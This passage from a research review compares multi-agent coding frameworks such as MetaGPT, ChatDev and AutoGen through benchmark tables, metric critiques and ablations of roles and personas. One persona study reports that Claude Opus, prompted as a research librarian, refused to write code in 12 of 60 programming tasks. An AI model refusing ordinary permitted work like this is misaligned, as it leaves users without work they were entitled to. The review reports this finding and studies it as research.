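- **Completeness** is the share of programs with no placeholder code.
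- **Executability** is the share of programs that compile and run directly.
- **Consistency** is the similarity between the request and the code. A model turns each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two.

| | GPT-Engineer | MetaGPT | ChatDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.5022 | 0.4834 | 0.5600 |
| Executability | 0.3583 | 0.4145 | 0.8800 |
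| Consistency | 0.7887 | 0.7601 | 0.8021 |
| Quality | 0.1419 | 0.1523 | 0.3953 |
| Time in seconds | 15.6 | 154.0 | 148.2 |
| Tokens | 7,183 | 29,279 | 22,949 |
| Lines of code | 70.2 | 153.3 | 144.3 |

Executability accounts for most of ChatDev's lead. If the two frameworks' programs had run equally often, ChatDev's quality score would have been about 22% higher than MetaGPT's instead of 160% higher. Qian and colleagues note that averaging the three measures gives a similar ranking, but the averages are much closer, at about 0.75 for ChatDev and 0.55 for MetaGPT.

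The quality score is the product of each system's average scores rather than an average of scores for individual programs, so it doesn't show how many programs were both complete and able to run. Based on the published figures, that share is between 44% and 56% for ChatDev and between 0% and 41% for MetaGPT, so ChatDev is ahead on this measure however much the two faults overlap.

The scores may also cover fewer than 1,200 programs. Every completeness and executability figure for ChatDev and its variants is a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, which is expected with a sample of 200 programs but very unlikely with 1,200.

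### A high score for a broken game

None of the three measures checks whether a program does its job. Suppose a snake game opens a window and draws a snake, but the snake doesn't respond to the arrow keys. The code has no placeholders, runs, and is full of words such as "snake" and "food", so the game could score about as well as one that works.

The measures also match ChatDev's procedure. Its code-completion step looks for placeholders and its system test starts the program, so ChatDev repairs the same faults that the first two measures count. This is a sensible way to build software, but it gives ChatDev an advantage over a system that focuses on something else, such as clear design. But the system test cannot explain the whole gap in executability, because 77% of ChatDev's programs already ran when the researchers stopped the chain after the first coding step.

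Consistency barely separates the systems. All three score between 0.76 and 0.81, and the difference between ChatDev and GPT-Engineer is not statistically significant.

MetaGPT beat GPT-Engineer, a single agent, by only 0.0104 in quality. It scored higher because more of its programs ran, but it scored lower on completeness and consistency and took about ten times as long. Qian and colleagues take the results as evidence that splitting a task into steps works better than solving it in one step. ChatDev's score fits that conclusion better than MetaGPT's does.

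GPT-Engineer is also a weak baseline for judging what a team adds, because it has no repair loop and ChatDev does.

### Tokens per line of code

Hong and colleagues also compare what they call productivity, the number of tokens a system uses for each line of code it produces:

$$\text{Productivity} = \frac{\text{tokens used}}{\text{lines of code}}$$

In the MetaGPT paper's test, MetaGPT used 124.3 tokens per line of code and ChatDev used 248.9. A lower number is supposed to mean better efficiency, but MetaGPT's was lower because its programs were more than three times as long. It used 62% more tokens per program than ChatDev.

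Calculating the same ratio from the figures in ChatDev's paper reverses the order:

| | GPT-Engineer | MetaGPT | ChatDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per line, MetaGPT's test | Not tested | 124 | 249 |
| Tokens per line, ChatDev's test | 102 | 191 | 159 |

The single agent uses the fewest tokens per line of code, but this ratio is a poor measure of efficiency because it rewards long code. If a system spends 10,000 tokens on a 50-line program, it uses 200 tokens per line. If it pads the same program to 100 lines using almost no extra tokens, the figure drops to about 100, although the user gets nothing more.

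Tokens per program that runs would be a more useful measure. ChatDev's figures work out to about 20,000 for GPT-Engineer, 26,000 for ChatDev and 71,000 for MetaGPT. This measure still counts a broken game as a success if it starts.

### People and GPT-4 disagree about MetaGPT

Qian and colleagues also showed pairs of programs to people and to GPT-4, and asked which was better.

| ChatDev against | Judge | ChatDev wins | Other system wins | Draw |
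|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer | People | 90.16% | 9.18% | 0.66% |
| GPT-Engineer | GPT-4 | 77.08% | 22.50% | 0.42% |
| MetaGPT | People | 88.00% | 7.92% | 4.08% |
| MetaGPT | GPT-4 | 57.08% | 37.50% | 5.42% |

ChatDev led MetaGPT by 80 percentage points when people judged the programs and by 20 when GPT-4 did. GPT-4 chose MetaGPT's program almost five times as often as people did.

One possible explanation is that people tried the programs while GPT-4 only read the code. MetaGPT's code might look well organized and still fail to start. Qian and colleagues do not describe the judging in enough detail to confirm this. They did randomize the order of the programs for the human judges and took steps to stop GPT-4 from favoring a program because of its position. GPT-4's percentages fit exactly 240 comparisons per system, so it probably judged only a fifth of the dataset.

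The disagreement matters because GPT-4 is the cheaper judge, which makes it tempting to use for large tests. Relying on it here would have made a lopsided comparison look fairly close.

### Why the winner changes

Counting how many programs ran at all gives a more direct comparison of the two papers. In MetaGPT's seven-task table, five of ChatDev's seven programs (71%) scored at least 2, meaning they ran. That is not far from the 88% in ChatDev's own test. All of MetaGPT's programs ran in its own table, while 41% ran in ChatDev's test.

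The underlying model probably explains much of MetaGPT's lead over ChatDev. When Hong and colleagues tried MetaGPT with different models on five SoftwareDev tasks, it scored 3.8 with GPT-4, 2.8 with GPT-3.5 and 1.4 with DeepSeek Coder 33B, an open model. The one-point difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is two-thirds as large as MetaGPT's lead over ChatDev in the main results. If Hong and colleagues ran ChatDev on GPT-3.5, as its developers did, they were partly comparing two models.

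Some of the remaining difference probably comes from how each paper defines a running program. ChatDev's measure requires a program to run directly, so a program with one missing import fails. In MetaGPT's test, a person could apparently fix the import and then give the program a 4.

ChatDev's setup also seems to have differed between the tests. It wrote an average of 78 lines in about two files in Hong and colleagues' test, but 144 lines in more than four files in Qian and colleagues' test. Different requests or an older version of ChatDev could explain this. MetaGPT's output varied less, at 162 lines with GPT-3.5 in its developers' test and 153 in the ChatDev developers' test.

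ChatDev therefore has the better evidence with GPT-3.5, at least on whether programs start. The papers do not establish which system is better with GPT-4, because neither team reports running both on it.

The executability figures of 88% and 41% both come from ChatDev's paper, so they do not contradict each other. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, contrasts them as if the 41% came from MetaGPT's paper. Meiklejohn is right, however, that the two teams used different tasks and measures, and that the field has no standard way to settle such disputes.

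### New results beside old scores

In July 2026, Ogunsusi and colleagues compared UA-ChatDev, their extension of ChatDev, with GPT-Engineer, MetaGPT and ChatDev on SRDD. Only the UA-ChatDev results are new, and they come from two different models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The scores for the three older systems are the 2024 figures rounded to three decimals, and the token counts are identical, so the comparison is not a new test of ChatDev's lead over MetaGPT.

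| System | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, GPT-3.5 (2024 figures) | 0.560 | 0.880 | 0.802 | 0.395 |
| UA-ChatDev without its uncertainty check, Gemma | 0.758 | 0.794 | 0.914 | 0.557 |
| UA-ChatDev, Gemma | 0.767 | 0.840 | 0.929 | 0.596 |
| UA-ChatDev without its uncertainty check, Qwen | 0.807 | 0.779 | 0.926 | 0.578 |
| UA-ChatDev, Qwen | 0.818 | 0.859 | 0.927 | 0.649 |

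With Qwen, quality rises from 0.395 to 0.649, but 72% of that increase remains without the uncertainty check the system is named after. With Gemma, the share is about 81%. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the newer models or from changes in how the programs were run and scored.

The consistency scores are the most suspicious. They exceed 0.91 in all four new rows, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 for the older systems. Ogunsusi and colleagues used the CodeBERT model for the embeddings. If Qian and colleagues used a different model, the two sets of scores are not comparable.

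The UA-ChatDev paper claims that its system beats existing ones on every measure, but the system's executability is below ChatDev's 0.880 with both Qwen and Gemma. Comparing results with and without the uncertainty check on the same model gives better evidence for the method. Adding the check raised executability by 8 percentage points with Qwen and by almost 5 with Gemma.

### When other researchers test what the software does

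Later researchers have relied more on tests of what the program does. *MetaAgent* (2025) criticizes earlier work for subjective scoring and gives each program one point for each of four checks it passes. Its automatically designed team beat MetaGPT on five software tasks. The paper included AutoGen only in a separate comparison on machine-learning tasks, so the results do not show whether MetaGPT or AutoGen builds better software.

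ChatDev did much worse on test cases than on its own measures. *Towards Realistic Project-Level Code Generation via Multi-Agent Collaboration and Semantic Architecture Modeling* (2025) introduced ProjectGen and compared it with ChatDev, MetaGPT and CodeS on DevBench, a set of software projects with tests. The experiments used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. ChatDev passed no test cases, while the other systems passed some.

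The researchers link ChatDev's failure to its assumption that a project has a fixed starting point, which many Python projects lack. ChatDev's system test runs `main.py`, which makes sense for a game but not for a library, a collection of functions for other programs to call. The score of zero may therefore reflect the type of project more than the quality of ChatDev's code. MetaGPT sometimes left out whole files or wrote incomplete functions.

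Neither MetaGPT nor ChatDev comes close to producing a large software project. *RPG* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several systems on recreating six well-known Python projects, including the data library pandas and the web framework Django, from general descriptions. The paper's own system, ZeroRepo, wrote nearly 36,000 lines per project on average, 3.9 times as much as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 68 times as much as the other baselines, which included MetaGPT and ChatDev. The second ratio implies that those baselines wrote roughly 530 lines per project, while the real pandas has over 106,000.

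These programs were too short to contain most of the required features. Claude Code, the strongest baseline, covered about 54% of the functionality and passed about 34% of the tests.

### MetaGPT against coding assistants

MetaGPT had mixed results in its most detailed recent test. *Compiling Large Multi-modal Requirement Documents into Runnable Software Systems* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three coding tools: OpenHands, an open-source agent system, and the agent modes of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The comparison also included the researchers' own system, ARC, which writes tests for each part of the software before writing the code. All five ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

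Each system had to rebuild parts of six websites from detailed requirements documents. Between 30 and 80 tests per site then clicked through the pages as a user would. The table gives the percentage of tests passed, averaged over three runs.

| Website (number of requirements) | MetaGPT | OpenHands | Cursor | Copilot | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookStack (32) | 76.7 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 52.2 | 91.1 |
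| Keep (35) | 55.6 | 40.0 | 40.7 | 69.6 | 91.9 |
| Stack Overflow (66) | 53.3 | 37.2 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 86.7 |
| PrestaShop (86) | 48.0 | 20.4 | 68.0 | 34.7 | 85.8 |
| 12306 (142) | 41.3 | 31.7 | 50.8 | 45.0 | 78.8 |
| Ctrip (152) | 18.8 | 15.0 | 36.3 | 23.8 | 75.4 |
| Average | 49 | 33 | 48 | 44 | 85 |

MetaGPT's average is about the same as Cursor's, given how much the scores varied between runs. It scored higher than Cursor on all three smaller sites and lower on the three larger ones. One might expect the opposite if a written procedure helped mainly by keeping large projects organized.

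MetaGPT used about 0.8 million tokens per site, compared with 3.9 million for Cursor and 21 million for ARC. But it took 43 minutes per site, about twice as long as Cursor.

The same systems also built 101 small Android apps, and here MetaGPT came last:

| | MetaGPT | OpenHands | Cursor | Copilot | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps that compiled | 23.3% | 32.7% | 59.9% | 85.1% | 100% |
| Tests passed, counting apps that did not compile as zero | 3.2% | 8.0% | 25.1% | 30.8% | 68.3% |

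One broken file can stop an entire Android app from compiling, while a website with a broken page may still pass tests on its other pages. MetaGPT had trouble with compilation, but even its apps that compiled passed only 13.9% of their tests, compared with 41.9% for Cursor's.

The setup may have contributed. Kong and colleagues gave OpenHands, Cursor and Copilot a project template, but describe giving MetaGPT only the requirements document. A template could matter a lot on Android, where an app needs the right build files. The requirements documents also followed a format designed for ARC, so ARC's lead is harder to interpret than the differences among the other four.

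This test replaced MetaGPT's usual one-line request with a detailed specification, so its Product Manager had less to contribute. The results show that a 2023 procedure running on a much newer model can match a popular coding assistant on some websites. The systems also differ in their tools and prompts, so we can't tell from this test how much the roles contributed.

### What about AutoGen?

*MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) implements more than 20 agent systems, including all three frameworks, in one codebase and gives them the same inputs, model settings and scoring rules. Of the three, it reports scores only for AutoGen, so it doesn't show how AutoGen compares with the other two. Its coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, also consist of small functions.

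| Model | Test | One model call | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | HumanEval | 85.4% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MBPP | 67.9% | 62.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | HumanEval | 88.4% | 75.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | MBPP | 76.5% | 54.9% |

AutoGen did worse than a single call to the same model in all four cases. Huang and colleagues tested an AutoGen program they wrote themselves, a basic conversation with memory and code execution. The result reflects that program more than AutoGen as a toolkit, since another developer could use AutoGen to write a better one.

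They found that MetaGPT's communication system made a negligible difference and that it was useful only for modest projects, so they replaced it with a simple linear sequence. They also concluded that MetaGPT's existing structure could not handle HumanEval or MBPP, although Hong and colleagues report scores on both. They adapted a version of ChatDev to SRDD.

The reversal between MetaGPT and ChatDev is not unusual. *MASLab* also shows that scoring rules can change a ranking. On a set of math problems, AgentVerse's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 25.6% when the researchers changed only the method of checking its answers. Another system dropped from first place to tenth under a different change of method.

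### Has anyone tested all three fairly?

One study, *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Collaboration Networks for Software Development* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2024), tested MetaGPT, ChatDev and AutoGen on the same software tasks with the same model, GPT-4o mini, but it also introduced a competing system. Its new benchmark covers 53 websites and games with 616 requirements, each with a test that checks whether the finished software meets it. A game test, for example, could press a key and check that the character moves. The automatic results agreed with human judgments 99.22% of the time.

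This is a much better measure than any in the two founding papers. It would detect a snake game that ignores the arrow keys, which ChatDev's quality score would miss, and it does not depend on a small group of raters. The comparison also uses the same model for every system, which MetaGPT's test probably did not.

The study's main finding is that EvoMAC, a system that changes its team of agents as it works, beat the best earlier system by 26.48 percentage points on the basic website requirements and by 34.78 on the basic game requirements. Hu and colleagues designed both EvoMAC and the benchmark, and the benchmark suits EvoMAC's method. EvoMAC writes its own tests from the request and repairs the code until it passes them. The benchmark's requests already list each requirement in a testable form, which leaves little for MetaGPT's Product Manager or ChatDev's design conversation to add.

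Nobody without a competing system seems to have tested all three frameworks together. AutoGen's score in such a test would also depend on who wrote its team of software agents. Researchers could address this by programming both MetaGPT's procedure and ChatDev's chat chain in AutoGen and running them on the same model, alongside a single agent with the same tools and token budget. This would compare the procedures without the differences in code, versions and settings that make the founding papers hard to reconcile.

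## Which part produces the gain?

The main scores for MetaGPT and ChatDev combine the effects of roles, a set order of work, messages between agents and running the code. In tests that separate these effects, running the code and spelling out useful steps usually help, while giving an agent a job title adds little by itself.

### MetaGPT's 19 points on HumanEval

With GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of the HumanEval problems. Hong and colleagues compare this with 67% for GPT-4 alone, a figure OpenAI published in March 2023. The gap of about 19 percentage points looks like strong evidence for the team, but most of it disappears with a better baseline, which is in the paper's own appendix. There, Hong and colleagues ran two OpenAI models from June 2023 five times under each of three conditions:

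| How they called the model | GPT-4 average | GPT-3.5 average |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval prompt, reply used as it came | 72.4% | 35.7% |
| HumanEval prompt, code extracted from the reply | 81.2% | 34.6% |
| Extra system prompt asking for Python code only | 80.0% | 57.7% |

When a model surrounds its code with explanations, a test program that runs the whole reply fails on the English text. Extracting the code with a simple text pattern raised GPT-4's average by nearly nine points. For GPT-3.5, a short system prompt about formatting added 22 points, which is more than MetaGPT's lead over the score OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

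Executable feedback accounts for 4.2 points of MetaGPT's score, so the team without it scored about 81.7%. The lead then breaks down as follows:

| Setup | HumanEval score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI's published figure | 67.0% | |
| GPT-4 with its code extracted | 81.2% | +14.2 |
| MetaGPT without executable feedback | 81.7% | +0.5 |
| MetaGPT with executable feedback | 85.9% | +4.2 |

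This leaves half a point for the roles, the documents and the order of work combined. That is less than one of HumanEval's 164 problems, each worth 0.6 points. GPT-4's five runs with extracted code varied by more than that, from 78.7% to 82.9%.

The half point is a rough estimate. MetaGPT may have used a different version of GPT-4 from the one in the appendix. Versions seem to matter, because GPT-4 scored 72.4% in the appendix even without code extraction, but 67% in OpenAI's test. If MetaGPT ran on an older, weaker version, the team contributed more than half a point. The roles could also have helped on some problems and hurt on others. HumanEval's problems are too small to infer much from the result about larger projects.

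The 4.2 points from executable feedback amount to about seven HumanEval problems. If MetaGPT's scores vary as much as GPT-4's did, two runs of the same system could easily differ by two or three points by chance, so HumanEval alone would not be enough to show that feedback helps. But feedback also added 5.4 points on MBPP, or about 23 of the 427 tasks, and it is unlikely that both gains are luck. On the SoftwareDev tasks, feedback reduced human corrections but barely changed the executability ratings, and token use rose by 27%.

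Since the Engineer runs its own tests, the part of the system with the best evidence behind it doesn't depend on having a team.

### Adding MetaGPT's roles one at a time

Hong and colleagues also tested teams of different sizes on software tasks. They started with an Engineer and added other roles, leaving out the QA Engineer throughout:

| Team | Lines of code | Cost | Human corrections | Executability (1 to 4) |
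|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 83 | $0.915 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Engineer, Product Manager | 112 | $1.059 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Engineer, Product Manager, Architect | 143 | $1.204 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Engineer, Product Manager, Project Manager | 205 | $1.251 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| All four | 191 | $1.385 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The improvement from 1.0 to 4.0 is the largest the scale allows, and it costs about 51% more. However, each figure is an average over just two tasks, so if one program moves up one level, the team's average rises by half a point. That is the difference between the two three-agent teams.

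The full team's programs scored a perfect 4.0 but needed an average of 2.5 corrections each, so people seem to have repaired them before rating them, as in the seven-task comparison with ChatDev.

Adding the Architect to the two-agent team raised executability by 0.5, and adding the Project Manager did not raise it, but adding both raised it by 2.0. The two roles could interact, since the Project Manager divides up the Architect's design and has less to work with without it. The difference could also be noise, since the test covered only two tasks. Every larger team included the Product Manager, so the test cannot show whether the requirements document still mattered once the Engineer had a design.

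The lone Engineer was probably not a fair baseline, because it lacked the design and task list it normally works from. Its programs failed completely on both tasks. GPT-Engineer is also a single agent and used the weaker GPT-3.5, yet 36% of its programs ran in ChatDev's test. The tasks were different, but one GPT-4 agent with suitable instructions could very likely get a small program to run. A better baseline would be a lone Engineer instructed to plan the files before writing them.

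The Engineer might also have benefited from a clearer request. In a separate test on five tasks with the full team, Hong and colleagues compared short requests, such as "Create a brick breaker game", with longer ones that explained the paddle, the ball and the goal. The requests grew from 13 words to 42 on average. Executability rose from 3.8 to 4.0, but so did the number of corrections, from 1.2 to 1.6. Testing the lone Engineer with the longer requests would have helped to show how much of the Product Manager's contribution a user could replace by adding two sentences to the request.

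### ChatDev after each step

Qian and colleagues ran a larger ablation. They stopped ChatDev's chain after each step and compared the scores, then tested the full chain without communicative dehallucination and without roles. All versions used GPT-3.5.

| Version of ChatDev | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after code writing | 0.4100 | 0.7700 | 0.7958 | 0.2512 |
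| Stopped after code completion | 0.6250 | 0.7400 | 0.7978 | 0.3690 |
| Stopped after code review | 0.5750 | 0.8100 | 0.7980 | 0.3717 |
| Full chain, including system testing | 0.5600 | 0.8800 | 0.8021 | 0.3953 |
| Full chain without dehallucination | 0.4700 | 0.8400 | 0.7983 | 0.3094 |
| Full chain without roles | 0.5400 | 0.5800 | 0.7385 | 0.2212 |

Quality rises at every step, which Qian and colleagues take as evidence that communication gradually improves the software. But code completion produced 82% of the improvement after the first draft, while system testing produced 16% and code review only 2%. Part of the gain from code completion comes from how the researchers defined quality, because their completeness score counts the placeholders that this step removes.

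Completeness then fell from 62.5% to 57.5% after code review, and to 56% after system testing. Perhaps the programmer agent sometimes left new placeholders in the files it revised, which would remain because the chain never returns to code completion. The drop after code review nearly canceled the benefit of that step, which had raised the share of programs that ran by seven points. System testing raised that share by another seven points and lowered completeness by only 1.5. Reading the code therefore raised the share of programs that ran as much as running it did, at least when reading came first and could catch the easy errors.

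Removing communicative dehallucination from ChatDev cut quality by 22%, mostly because more programs contained placeholders. This is the most direct evidence that ChatDev's dialogue helps. However, asking questions also adds model calls, so a control that used the same number of calls for something else, such as having the programmer agent reread its code, would show whether the questions themselves matter.

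### "Prefer GUI design"

Removing the roles did the most damage, cutting quality by 44%. The full chain without roles even scored below the first draft with roles. (The printed quality scores for the last two versions in the table are slightly lower than the product of their three measures, which would be 0.315 without dehallucination and 0.231 without roles. The order of the versions doesn't change.)

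ChatDev's role prompts contain more than job titles, which weakens this result, at first sight the best evidence for roles in any of the three founding papers. Qian and colleagues found that a programmer whose role included "prefer GUI design" wrote programs with a graphical interface, while one without a role wrote programs that ran only on the command line. A reviewer described as careful and focused on bugs found more faults than one without that description, whose comments were too general for the programmer to do much with.

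"Prefer GUI design" is a requirement that the user left out. A plain instruction such as "Give the program a graphical interface" might have the same effect without calling the model a programmer. Qian and colleagues removed the job titles and these instructions together, so we cannot tell from their ablation which of the two mattered.

The largest change was in the share of programs that ran, which fell from 88% to 58% without roles. The simpler interface doesn't explain this drop either, since command-line programs should usually be easier to run than graphical ones. One possible reason is that command-line programs often wait for the user to type something, and Python raises an error if the test supplies no input. The vaguer reviews could also have left more bugs in the code.

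### Checking code in a separate conversation

Wu and colleagues compared AutoGen's supply-chain team, in which a separate Safeguard checks the Writer's code, with a single agent that did both jobs. They used 100 coding tasks, half safe and half unsafe. They measured how well each system identified unsafe code with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of its warnings that were correct) and recall $R$ (the share of unsafe tasks it caught):

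$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The separate Safeguard raised the F1 score by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5. Wu and colleagues conclude that the multi-agent design is necessary. The result supports checking the code separately, especially with a weak model. But the Safeguard is essentially a second call to the same model with its own instructions, which a developer could make without setting up a team. The test also measured only whether the systems recognized unsafe code, not whether they wrote correct code.

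The much smaller gain with GPT-4 suggests that stronger models need less help to keep the two jobs apart. If that trend has continued, the benefit may be even smaller with current models.

### Do expert personas write better code?

Research on persona prompts changes only the words that tell a model who it is, which none of these ablations does. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 papers that use personas to improve performance and lists the MetaGPT paper among those without a no-persona control. MetaGPT's ablation removes whole agents, so it never compares the same agent with and without a profile.

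Luz de Araujo and colleagues then tested nine open models on 27 question-answering tasks covering facts, reasoning and mathematics. Prompts such as "You are an expert in math" helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and type of expert. The best case was Llama 3.1 70B, which improved on 37% of the tasks when the prompt named a fairly specific field. But when Gemma 2 27B was prompted as a very narrow expert, it did worse on 22% of the tasks and better on only 11%.

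Giving the model irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, did more harm, lowering accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. MetaGPT also names its roles, such as Alice for the Product Manager. This result doesn't show that the names hurt MetaGPT, but details added for realism can't be assumed to be harmless.

The evidence is less favorable for code. According to *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), long expert personas improved scores in five of the eight categories of MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, but lowered the coding score by 0.65 points on a ten-point scale. Each category has only ten questions, so this is weak evidence on its own.

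In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test on code. They gave two models 12 programming tasks with automated tests, five times each, under four conditions: no persona, two different engineers and a research librarian. Each persona was several paragraphs of biography with no instructions on how to write code.

| Persona | Claude Opus 4.8: tests passed | Claude Opus 4.8: change in length | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: change in length |
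|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | | 96.8% | |
| Maya, an engineer who values structure | 86.9% | +16% | 95.7% | −3% |
| Ron, a minimalist startup engineer | 89.7% | −30% | 96.0% | −25% |
| Linnea, a research librarian | 67.1% | −20% | 94.5% | −9% |

Neither engineer persona did better than no persona. The personas mostly changed the style of the answers, and part of Ron's effect may come from a remark in his biography that his code tends to be short. Both models passed over 90% of the tests without a persona, which left little room for improvement. A persona might still help on harder tasks.

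The librarian persona shows that a role prompt can seriously harm performance. Claude Opus opened most of its answers by explaining that it was not a programmer, and in 12 of 60 cases it wrote no code. GPT-5.5 never did this. A role prompt can therefore work well on one model and badly on another, which matters in frameworks such as MetaGPT that let developers assign different models to different roles.

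### A job title or a procedure?

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, tested GPT-4o mini on several datasets with a job title such as "Engineer", with a written procedure based on expert knowledge of how to approach the task, with both, and with neither. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for the four classification tasks.

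| Prompt | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| "Engineer" | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| No role, expert procedure | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| "Engineer", expert procedure | 64.3 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 94.6 |

The role label alone changed nothing, and "Data Scientist", "Researcher" and "Data Analyst" did hardly any better. The procedure without any role more than doubled the score on Yelp. Adding the label to the procedure slightly raised some scores and slightly lowered others.

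This supports written procedures, but these instructions were unusually helpful because they included advice on solving the particular task. MetaGPT, by contrast, uses the same procedure for a snake game and a customer database. When the model wrote its own plan, it scored about the same as it did without one. The expert's knowledge seems to have helped more than the division into steps.

A strict format can also make planning worse. Orogat and colleagues used the planning feature of CrewAI, another role-based framework, to compare answering directly with planning first, either in free text or in a fixed format. On 100 competition math problems, the open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 80% without a plan, 76% with a free-text plan and 48% with a fixed-format plan. The model broke the fixed format on 49% of the problems.

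Orogat and colleagues attribute most of the weaker models' lost accuracy to such formatting failures. These failures can't explain all of the loss, because GPT-4.1 never broke the format and its accuracy still fell from 86% to 60% on the same problems. The newest models in the test, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, handled the format without errors and lost little or no accuracy. They also gained almost nothing from planning, and took between 2.5 and 15 times as long with the fixed format. Larger software projects may need plans more than these short problems do.

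Removing a whole specialist can still make a team's results much worse. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a team that answers questions using public data, with separate agents to clarify the question, find the data, analyze it and write the report. The researchers removed one agent at a time and left the coordinating agent to fill the gap. Across five models, judges preferred the full team in at least 76% of comparisons when the analysis agent was missing, and in at least 79.5% when the data-finding agent was missing. This is good evidence that those steps need proper instructions, but the test has the same weakness as MetaGPT's ablation because removing each specialist also removed its instructions.

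### The same team with and without roles

The cleanest test of roles keeps every agent in place and changes the prompts. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Division of Labor* with a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer working on math and science problems. In the role-free version, three agents spoke in the same order but all received the same prompt to continue solving the problem together. Both teams used the same model and had up to six rounds.

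Assigning roles led the agents to divide the work. In the competition math test, all three agents gave their own answer in at most 12% of first rounds with roles, compared with about 85% or more without them. But the first answers were no better with roles. Accuracy was about the same for two of the three models, and gpt-oss-120b did 5 percentage points better without roles.

The teams differed more after a wrong first answer. An evaluator that knew the solution checked each submitted answer and gave a hint if it was wrong. With Google's Gemma 4 on 1,600 competition problems, the role-free team corrected 61% of its wrong first answers, while the team with roles corrected 22%. The Reviewer often refused to approve an answer, so its team received less feedback. When the researchers kept the role prompts but had the team submit an answer in every round, the correction rate on a set of 400 problems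 rose from 20% to 61%.

Feedback mattered far more than roles in this experiment. When Yang and colleagues hid the evaluator's feedback from the role-free team, it corrected only 5% of its wrong answers and usually repeated the same mistake. The benefit of feedback here resembles that of running code, although the evaluator's hints were probably more useful than most error messages because the evaluator could see the correct solution. The researchers describe the comparison with feedback as exploratory because they added it after settling on their original plan.

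They also enforced the roles through fixed message formats, somewhat like MetaGPT's. The Planner's format, for example, had no field for a final answer. Between 8% and 17% of these runs never finished because the agents kept sending invalid messages. Overall accuracy fell slightly for one model and did not change significantly for the other two.

### Five ways to organize one model

Even if roles matter less than they seem to, how agents exchange their work could still make a difference. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) tested this on forecasting. The study kept the model (Claude Opus 4.6), the tools and the basic prompt the same because a team with access to more information may do better for that reason alone.

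The agents estimated the probability of 100 events from the prediction market Polymarket, such as political and sports results. The score was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

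| How the agents worked | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of researcher, analyst and forecaster | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Three separate forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| A planner who directs specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate in which agents criticize each other | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until the forecasts nearly agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

The fixed sequence, which is closest to MetaGPT's procedure, ranked first and the two discussion-based methods ranked last, but no difference between two methods was statistically significant. A second analysis gave tentative evidence that discussing until the agents agree is worse than the three best methods. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming most of the other differences would take about 1,100 to 2,500 questions. Differences on software tasks may be larger and easier to detect, but MetaGPT's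 role ablation used only two tasks.

The fixed sequence scored barely better than the three averaged forecasts but used 3.6 times as many tokens, so its small advantage could come from the extra computation instead of the order of work. The results also may not carry over to programming, because a programming team can run its code and find out that it is wrong, while forecasting agents get no such feedback before the event happens.

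## How do these teams of agents fail?

These teams fail more often than not, even when asked to write small, well-known programs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) tested ChatDev and MetaGPT, both running GPT-4o, on the same 30 programming tasks. The set, called ProgramDev, includes Tic-Tac-Toe, chess and Sudoku. The researchers kept the tasks fairly easy to isolate problems in the teamwork.

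People checked the finished programs. Percentages in the paper's appendix imply that ChatDev got 10 of the 30 right (33%) and MetaGPT 12 (40%), a difference too small to rank them. Manus, a commercial agent, got 60% right on ProgramDev, but its makers do not release the full records that would help explain this result.

### How 150 records became 14 types of failure

Six experts read 150 traces, which are written records of runs, including the messages, tool calls and results. The traces came from five systems: ChatDev, MetaGPT, AG2, the bug-fixing team HyperAgent, and a team that operates simulated apps in the AppWorld test. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them. The experts started without a list of failures to look for. They described each problem they saw, compared it with problems in other systems, and stopped when they found nothing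 new in further traces. Social scientists call this approach grounded theory.

The result was the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), with 14 types of failure in three groups. To check that different people would apply it in the same way, three annotators independently labeled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

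$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

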